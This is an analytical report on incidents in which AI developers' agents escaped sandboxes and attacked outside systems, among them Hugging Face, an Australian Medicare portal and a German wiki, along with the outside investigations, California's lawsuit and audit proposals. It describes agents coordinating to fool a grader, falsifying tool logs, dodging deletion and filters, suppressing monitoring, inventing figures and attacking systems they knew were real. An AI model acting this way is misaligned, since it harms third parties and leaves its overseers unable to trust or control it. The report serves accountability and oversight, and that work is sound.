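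On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigators would examine the period from June 26 to July 13 and answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The other six resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind.

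Wijk and colleagues did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the compromise extended, whether OpenAI had investigated properly or whether its remedies would work, because these questions were outside their scope. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't run the research model that had done most of the damage or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They could ask for more data, and several times they received it. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators could publish the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

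The dates are the easiest of these terms to criticise. The period began on June 26, so it excluded the internet access that OpenAI's staff had noticed a month earlier. It ended on July 13, so it also excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems and how the company finally discovered what had happened. The June 27 decision to let the test continue fell within the period, but none of the seven questions covered it. The METR and Redwood report therefore gives a lot of information about the agents but very little about OpenAI, which was supposed to contain them.

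OpenAI also used its right to redact. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators could still state at the top of the report whether anything important was missing, and they wrote that OpenAI had made no other redactions that mattered to their conclusions. This gives readers some protection if they trust the investigators' judgement of what matters.

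In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for sharing so much while its own investigation continued.

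That footnote is a better reason for caution than the free computing, which was used for analysis and did not compensate anyone for their time. An investigator who needs to be invited back can report every fact accurately and still soften the emphasis. OpenAI had commented on emphasis and tone as well as accuracy, and the investigators made changes in response. Readers cannot tell how much difference this made without seeing the earlier drafts.

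OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had promised. The agreement was for a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and noted that the data was incomplete. During the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

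The extra visits, beyond the two days in the agreement, corrected the researchers' misunderstanding of one of the central participants. For much of the investigation, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a stage in a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of one agent, which had organised hundreds of others.

OpenAI mostly addressed the excluded subjects itself. It acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee its safety work and have reviewed the remedies. Neither gives the public the check that an unrestricted outside investigation would. On the day both reports came out, Forlini (2026), in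 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, listed what the company had still not disclosed.

### What METR and Redwood found

Roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were running the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5 per cent were running GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public version.

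Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that an automated grader would check how they got each flag, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. They had not set out to attack Hugging Face, but when one of them found working Hugging Face credentials, others saw a chance to look for information about how the grader worked.

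As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running the check that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get around. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined in. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they gave the value of helping the other agents as a reason to take part. An access rule that treats each agent as an isolated user would have been the wrong defence, because the agents shared credentials and working methods. When one agent found a gap, hundreds could soon use it.

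At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators thought an outside process had probably killed them, but did not know what it was. OpenAI's report doesn't mention this mass stop. It matters because the attack slowed sharply afterwards, well before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. There is no evidence that a security control limited the damage at that point.

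Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They spot-checked the results and found errors, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably fairly reliable, since they rest on large numbers of records and some direct checks. The explanations of what agents were trying to do deserve somewhat less confidence, because they depend more on the model's choice of passages.

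### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts mostly agree about what happened at Hugging Face. They disagree more about motives and about how much OpenAI knew.

OpenAI's report presents the attack as cheating, with agents trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, which is more convincing because agents that could already calculate any flag had little need to steal one. But some agents did download private test data, and there is no reason to expect all 700 agents involved to have had the same motive. The remedy depends on the motive, because removing answers from places where agents might find them would stop ordinary cheating but do less about agents that want to interfere with the grading.

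The accounts also differ on tampering with records. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and Redwood found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read different records, but OpenAI's report doesn't say whether they do.

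A smaller discrepancy is that OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials found on July 10, while the METR and Redwood report mentions two. Perhaps the agent posted two at first and the rest later. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, but it shows that careful reports based on the same company's records can disagree on a simple number.

News reports have sometimes been more favourable to OpenAI than its own account. DT Next wrote that the agents broke into the software repository in late May and early July without OpenAI's researchers realising it. According to OpenAI, an internal team had noticed the forbidden internet access in May, and responders had identified the message board in June. Staff knew some of what had happened but had not understood how serious it was.

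Swarm traces, the reconstruction from public traces, mainly adds further examples of the agents' behaviour, such as ignoring a warning from Hugging Face, trying to remove traces of their work and searching Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about the test. DT Next cautions that it isn't clear which attempts succeeded. A shortened link can show that an agent prepared a request, but not what came back. OpenAI's report does confirm that agents had working credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform and accessed it, which supports the researchers' account of the Slack searches.

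Public traces can also fill in details that a company chooses to leave out. OpenAI's report describes agents using somebody else's account to store files and software images on an affected service, which it calls only "Organization 1". The September researchers describe agents uploading images to Docker Hub, a public service for sharing packaged software. This may well be the same service.

OpenAI told reporters that it had not had a chance to review the September findings, but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating. It expected checking cases and notifying affected third parties to take months. Its agents had been active on the internet at least four months before this statement, so some of those third parties may have deleted the logs they would need to check for themselves.

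### Which of OpenAI's claims have outside support

OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But the advisers were assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI's report does not separate what they checked from what OpenAI concluded on its own. The table below therefore counts only evidence that someone outside OpenAI has put on record, or that OpenAI attributes to a named outsider.

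| What OpenAI claims | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Strong. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, and Wijk and colleagues read the agents' transcripts |
| The intrusion took place on July 11 to 13 | Strong. Hugging Face described movement through its systems over a weekend, and its records end on July 13 |
| An unreleased research model did most of it | Good, but based on transcripts that OpenAI supplied |
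| Agents had administrator access to the repository on June 26 | Partial. Wijk and colleagues saw the transcript of one agent from that day |
| The repository software had previously unknown flaws | Good. Willison notes that its maker's release notes credit eight vulnerabilities to OpenAI |
| The agents did not compromise the cloud company Modal, where they took over a customer's sandbox | A statement by Modal, as quoted by OpenAI |
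| Staff noticed forbidden internet access in May and let a test continue on June 27 | None |
| Agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May had no connection with the July attack | None |
| The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products | None |
| Safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack | None |
| Its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach | None |
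| It has strengthened its sandboxes and its response to incidents | None |

Some of OpenAI's claims that lack outside support are more doubtful than others. The company had little reason to invent the admission that its staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue, because it makes the company look worse. Its statement about customer data is more doubtful, because customers care about that claim most and OpenAI benefits if they believe it.

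That statement may well be true, but it is hard to take entirely on trust because on July 19 agents running another internal model gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the service that stores them, including some that belonged to the company's own security monitoring tool. To test OpenAI's claim, an investigator would need to know what each secret opened and whether anyone had used it, and would need logs from the systems it opened. METR and Redwood's agreement excluded both that date and this subject.

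The claim about public products has a similar weakness. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that giving agents the instructions and software from its coding product could cut the rate at which they attack infrastructure by more than 99 per cent. It would be useful for others to reproduce this, but even then it would not show how safe OpenAI's research environment is, because the company deliberately runs many tests there without those safeguards.

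### The alarm that would have sounded earlier

Since the attack, OpenAI has expanded its use of AI models to monitor its agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says that if the current version of this system had been running in July, it would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

An alarm on July 9 could plausibly have come soon enough, because the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on July 11. By July 9, they had already set up the message board and reached the internet. Their reasoning was often explicit. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and flagging that would not have required a subtle detector.

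It is much less clear whether an alarm would have stopped them. OpenAI received an alarm on June 27, investigated it correctly up to a point and decided to carry on. A page on July 9 would have helped only if the people who received it had reacted differently. OpenAI has changed its rules so that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This may be the more valuable reform, but the claim about the earlier page doesn't show whether it will work.

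The monitor's false alarm rate would also affect how people respond. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, staff would have 300 false alarms to rule out. At the full half hour each, that would take 150 hours, and staff could easily start dismissing alarms. OpenAI's report doesn't give a false alarm rate, so the public can't tell whether the system would have singled out the attack or listed it among many false alarms.

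An outsider could check much of this without a new incident. OpenAI would freeze the current monitor and run it on the stored July transcripts, then on a large batch of transcripts from tests where nothing went wrong. The outsider would count the alarms in each set and note when the July alarms were raised. The monitor might do well only because its designers had studied this attack, so the outsider should also test it on misconduct the designers had not seen. OpenAI already has most of the records needed, and METR and Redwood would have been in a good position to do the work if their agreement had allowed it.

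### OpenAI's SOC 2 report and the attack

The forbidden internet access in May, the administrator access on June 26 and the alert on June 27 all happened during the period covered by OpenAI's 2026 SOC 2 report, which ended on June 30. The agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks later.

The audit's scope explains this timing better than an oversight by the auditor would. The agents escaped from a research environment, and OpenAI's public list of audited products includes no research environments. Extending the audit period to the end of July or testing more controls on the listed products would not have brought one into scope.

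The auditor may still have tested some controls that the research and product environments share. If it tested how OpenAI responds to security alerts, and the sample included the June 27 alert, it would typically have checked that staff had investigated the alert promptly, identified a cause and recorded a decision. By OpenAI's account, staff had investigated the alert, found the cause and reached a decision, so the auditor could reasonably have recorded a pass. The mistake was in the decision, and to catch it the auditor would have needed to understand what the agents might do next, which the responders had not foreseen.

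The attack shows that a developer can hold a current SOC 2 report while its agents have administrator control of an internal system and its staff know that something is wrong. It provides no evidence that the report was wrong about the products it covered, but it does not show that those products were secure either, because the investigations barely examined them.

A SOC 2 audit is based on a company's promises to its customers, so the auditor had no particular reason to ask whether test agents could attack a third party such as Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report any agent that got out of its sandbox, it would have had to disclose the internet access its staff noticed in late May, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

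## Other security incidents at AI developers and how they came to light

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later, and by the following day it had found three break-ins by its own models. Meta disclosed a case in August, and OpenAI disclosed several more in September. Outside researchers found another that OpenAI had not made public.

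The table lists the main cases, along with three ordinary breaches at AI developers. The delays run from the event to its public disclosure, and a range means only the month of the event is known.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Made public | What failed | Did outsiders see the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | OpenAI, by April 2023 | July 2024 (at least 15 months) | Access to internal messaging | None known |
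| Open database at DeepSeek | Unknown | The security company Wiz, January 2025 | January 29, 2025 | No password on the database | Yes, Wiz found them open |
| OpenAI customer details stolen from Mixpanel, a supplier | November 2025 | Mixpanel, by November 9 | November 26, 2025 (17 days) | The supplier's security | Mixpanel held them |
| OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | OpenAI, in testing | September 16, 2026 (320 to 350 days) | Limits on uploads | None known |
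| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, July 24 | July 30, 2026 (91 to 120 days) | Internet block in a contractor's tests | The contractor; a wider review was planned |
| Agents fill a German wiki with messages | May and June 2026 | The site's administrator, June; OpenAI, later | September 4, 2026 (116 days) | Read-only internet access | Yes, the edits were public |
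| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 19, 2026, Australian time | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 24, 2026 (97 days) | Limits on the agent, and the portal's own security | The agency had its own logs |
| Meta model hacks another company | By August 2026 | Unclear | August 6, 2026 | Internet block in a contractor's tests | The contractor ran the test |
| OpenAI agent gets past an internet filter | September 20, 2026 | OpenAI, within days | By September 25, 2026 (5 days at most) | Filter on internet addresses | None known |

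### Break-ins during a contractor's tests

Irregular builds hacking tests for AI developers and helps run them. In its tests for Anthropic, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

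According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had got into a real organisation's systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Over four runs it took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
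- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further in.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application with well-known techniques.

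Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developer intends. The open connection explains how the models got out, but it doesn't excuse everything they did next. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on, whereas the research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents, but a model that attacks systems it knows to be real would still be dangerous if it got out some other way.

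Anthropic's staff found all three incidents within a day of starting the review. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's transcripts for between 85 and 114 days. Only about one run in 23,500 involved a break-in, so an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one.

Three days after finding the incidents, Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the victims. Neither of the two victims it reached had noticed anything. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review but was not a disinterested party, because the tests had run on Irregular's machines. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. About a month later, Anthropic was still planning an outside review.

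The count of three was not final. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

Meta's case also involved Irregular. In a report carried by SHOOTonline (2026), Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company because of a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's testing. The two developers' failures may well have had the same cause. If so, an auditor who examined only the developers' own computers would have missed it in both cases, and one inspection of the contractor might have prevented both incidents.

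### The Medicare statistics portal

The best-documented of OpenAI's other cases concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending when it broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. In November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* assembled a timeline. In Australian time it runs as follows:

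- June 19 (June 18 in the United States). The agent finds a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It reads program files and settings, and creates a small test file.
- August 12. By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- September 10. OpenAI emails a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for security tips.
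- September 11. The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- September 15. They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline.
- September 19. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.
- September 24. The government tells the public.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The reporting delay is harder to defend. The vulnerability stayed open for 88 days after the agent found it, and OpenAI had a record of it for at least 34 of those days. Anyone else who discovered it could have used it during that time.

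Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for its late notice of the break-in by an AI agent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said investigators would look into why the government's own systems had missed it. The government was also slow to pass on the news, which took nine days to get from an agency inbox to the AI Safety Institute.

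OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Unlike most outsiders, Services Australia could check this against its own logs. In an internal briefing, the agency also reported no evidence that anyone had accessed personal information. This supports OpenAI's account, though the agency had failed to notice the intrusion in June.

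Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's contacts with three other websites as "entirely normal". One of them belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before turning to the Medicare portal. It apparently obtained nothing from the institute that it shouldn't have, but even a failed attempt to reach restricted data isn't normal use.

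### The German wiki

On May 11, 2026, automated accounts began editing DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers that had received about ten edits in the previous 20 years. They made more than 15,000 edits. Four independent researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray AI agents.

Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the agents were apparently answering timed questions that required web searches, and that they used the site to leave answers and advice for one another. The site's administrator thought the pages were spam and started deleting about 100 a day, while the agents created about 400 a day. When the agents worked out that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they gave some new pages names beginning with "ZZZ".

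The agents were mostly meant to read the internet without writing to it. Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki* explains that the wiki's old software accepted edits in a form the restriction did not block. On June 20, one agent posted instructions for getting around another network limit, and 14 minutes later a second agent replied that they worked.

The researchers had to work out whose agents these were. About half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and 98.5 per cent of the suspicious edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This evidence was suggestive at best, because anyone can choose a username and Azure has many customers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, relaying Reuters, adds that OpenAI employees had visited the site after the activity, which is a stronger clue.

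OpenAI had not confirmed the link when the story broke on September 4, but it has since done so in effect. It said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. That explanation makes little sense if the agents were someone else's. OpenAI's statement doesn't confirm the researchers' count of edits or their reading of the agents' motives.

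Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published. OpenAI denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. An outside security researcher called the activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI also disputed. The agents seem to have left a volunteer with thousands of unwanted pages. Whether that counts as a security incident depends on the definition, and OpenAI used its own.

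### OpenAI's disclosures in September

On September 16, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes several. In one, a model that was looking up earnings in a California county found an exposed access key for somebody's data service and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

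Other incidents were disclosed months after they happened. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the file uploads to October 2025, nearly a year before the disclosure. In another incident, from April 2026, agents that were supposed to use only local files put some files on the public internet to share them with one another. This became public 139 to 168 days later.

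One of the six reports may cover an event that OpenAI had already disclosed. In it, models used an internal software repository as a message board while they looked for missing files, which closely resembles the notes OpenAI described in its August report on the Hugging Face attack. Anyone adding up OpenAI's disclosures could easily count the same event twice. OpenAI warned that the six reports were not a full account of its cases and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

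They also left out some of what outsiders had found. Global News reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

On September 20, four days after the six reports, another agent escaped its restrictions during a training run. Press Trust of India reported that it had bypassed a filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25 it had said that it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had tools. An Associated Press report that month instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

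### Ordinary break-ins and leaks

Human intruders and carelessness have also caused breaches at AI developers. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. It believed the hacker was a private individual, and no customer information had been stolen.

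Attackers can also obtain an AI developer's data through its suppliers. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse traffic on the website for its API, including the names and email addresses of API users. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25, and OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI's own servers had not been breached, so an audit of those servers could not have found the problem.

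The Chinese developer DeepSeek left a database open to the internet without a password. The security company Wiz found it in January 2025 and saw more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Even a company that fixes such a fault quickly can't tell whether anyone else got in earlier unless it kept good access logs.

Anthropic had two leaks in late March 2026. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that a misconfigured publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public. Five days later, a routine software update included the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Neither leak required a break-in. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data would not have protected files that the company had itself made public.

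None of these leaks is known to have included model weights, and no developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of an unreleased frontier model. People with legitimate access have leaked weights, however. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In early 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Both leaks came to light because the leakers published the weights, which a thief would not need to do.

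### Who noticed first

In six of the seven incidents where the order of discovery is reasonably clear, an outsider or a later review of old records seems to have found what the agent had done before the developer's live monitoring did. The seven are the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's first three cases, the Medicare breach, the wiki and the September 20 escape, which looks like the only exception. Developers' overall detection record might be better than this suggests, since OpenAI found the six cases reported on September 16 during training or evaluation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

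The victims were little better at detecting incidents. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but Services Australia and the two victims that Anthropic reached did not. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore miss many incidents.

With Meta's case added to the seven, four of the eight incidents involved a contractor's system. The contractor was Irregular in all four, and they may have resulted from only one or two configuration mistakes, so they are not good evidence that half of all such incidents start with contractors. They do show that developers relied on a contractor's sandbox without checking whether it was closed. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet route before the tests began could have helped.

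Recent incidents will seem to have surfaced quickly whether or not detection has improved, because a list compiled in November 2026 can't yet include September incidents that take 100 days to surface. The September 20 escape became public within five days, compared with 97 for the Medicare breach. OpenAI's monitoring might have improved between the two, but the shorter delay isn't enough to show that it did.

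### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without adequate controls. The state argues that this conduct violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

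California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is higher than the number OpenAI has disclosed or outside researchers have found. The state's figure was made public without a list of the incidents or a definition of losing control.

The wording has also shifted from loss of control to cyber incident. Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A loss of control could be much smaller than a cyber incident, such as an agent uploading a file it should have kept local. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly cautions that these are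 cases the company reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. No court has ruled on any of the allegations, but the public record already supports some of them better than others:

| What California alleges | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI has acknowledged that early signals could have led to a faster response |
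| OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it | OpenAI's report describes an internal alert on July 19 and its responders' discovery of Hugging Face credentials the next day |
| Agents accessed foreign government databases that store sensitive health information | Australia confirmed the Medicare breach, but called the portal non-sensitive |
| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems | OpenAI's report confirms it |
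| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Disputed. The state says it received mostly public material and redacted messages; OpenAI says it engaged constructively |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | A question for the court |

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the state has described this correctly, it may matter more than the number 80, because a developer that relies on monitoring to count incidents could miss those in which an agent disabled the monitoring.

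OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations. In his published statements, he neither disputed nor explained the figure of 80. The independent report is a limited answer to the suit because METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether its safeguards were adequate.

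The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Even so, the order would probably matter more than the fines. The evidence that OpenAI has to produce during the case might be the most useful result for outsiders.

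### Why the cases give no rate or ranking

Anthropic had a higher rate of incidents per run than OpenAI, although it had only four disclosed hacking incidents and OpenAI had more than 80 reported losses of control. Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 21 per million. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and 80 incidents in just one billion would be 0.08 per million, less than a 250th of Anthropic's rate.

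Neither comparison is meaningful, because Anthropic counted only hacking tests in which the model could have reached the internet, while the billions of runs OpenAI counted include training runs that probably gave the agent no occasion to attack anyone. The developers also differ in what they count as one incident. Anthropic treated four runs against the same company as one incident, and the attack on Hugging Face is usually counted as one although about 700 agents took part.

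Developers also differ in how much they search for incidents. Anthropic would have had no incidents to report in July if it had not reviewed its transcripts, and it would have looked safer. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked for them. Among the companies that have recently reported similar cases, The Indian Express names only one other, Moonshot AI.

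A fair comparison would need the same definition of an incident, the same kinds of run and a search with a known miss rate. An outsider could measure the miss rate by planting 50 fake break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds 45, it probably catches about 90 per cent of real break-ins that resemble the fakes, but it may catch far fewer of the others.

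## Planned outside assessments of AI developers

A developer can invite outsiders to plant fake break-ins or attempt real ones before anything goes wrong. Specialists have begun such planned assessments at the largest AI companies, often in research systems that commercial auditors leave out. Most of this work so far has examined how models behave, and very little has tested whether someone could steal one.

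### A standard for protecting weights

In August 2026 RAND proposed 262 controls that assessors could use to test developers against SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for American federal agencies. FedRAMP draws on the same catalogue, so many assessors already know how to test such controls. The proposed controls address 31 types of attack that RAND considered highly feasible.

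RAND expects a developer to need six to 12 months to put the controls in place. A developer that began on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027. An auditor who wanted to see the controls work for a full year could not report before 2028, unless the developer already had most of them.

To see what testing a single control involves, take one from a separate RAND list: "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." The SL3 set presumably has its own version. An assessor would ask for:

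- a list of every place that holds a copy of the weights, and an account of how the company compiled it
- the encryption settings for each place, and the names of those who hold the keys
- the people and programs allowed to decrypt the weights, with the approval for each
- a log of every decryption in the past year.

All four could look fine while the control fails, so the assessor would also have to test the control. The assessor could move an encrypted copy of the weights to a clean computer and check whether it loads without the key, or log in as an engineer who isn't allowed to read the weights and try to read them. They could also compare the decryption log with the list of approved people and programs, and search the company's storage for very large files that nobody had listed.

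A review of documents alone would probably miss the most important gap, which is that engineers without approved access to the weights could still get at them by changing the program that runs the model. On ordinary hardware a model can't run while encrypted, so the machines that serve customers hold readable weights in memory. Suppose the company has approved 40 employees and that one program for access to the weights, and 600 engineers can change the program. The policy, the access list and the access log would all be accurate, but about 600 people could get at the weights. The assessor would find this only by asking what an engineer could make the program do.

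### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

RAND's 262 controls concern the protection of weights, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at much more. Their frontier AI auditors would verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Their four categories of risk are information security (which includes model theft), misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

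They also want the auditor to examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have excluded its research environment from an audit in the months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
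| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best current practice; the recommended starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper again, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | More confident findings on systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
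| AAL-4 | Enough to detect serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues name four obstacles. Audits could turn into box-ticking, there are too few auditors, developers have weak incentives to take part, and nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels. To keep quality up, they suggest an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. Insurers, government buyers and laws requiring audits could provide some of the incentive.

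The author list includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors. These staff know assessment work better than almost anyone, but their organisations would gain if developers adopted the proposal.

### Money, permission, secrecy and people

Cost looks like the smallest of the practical problems. If a specialist spent an average of one day on each of RAND's 262 controls and charged $3,000 a day, the assessment would cost $786,000, about 1 per cent of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The time per control and the daily rate are both guesses.

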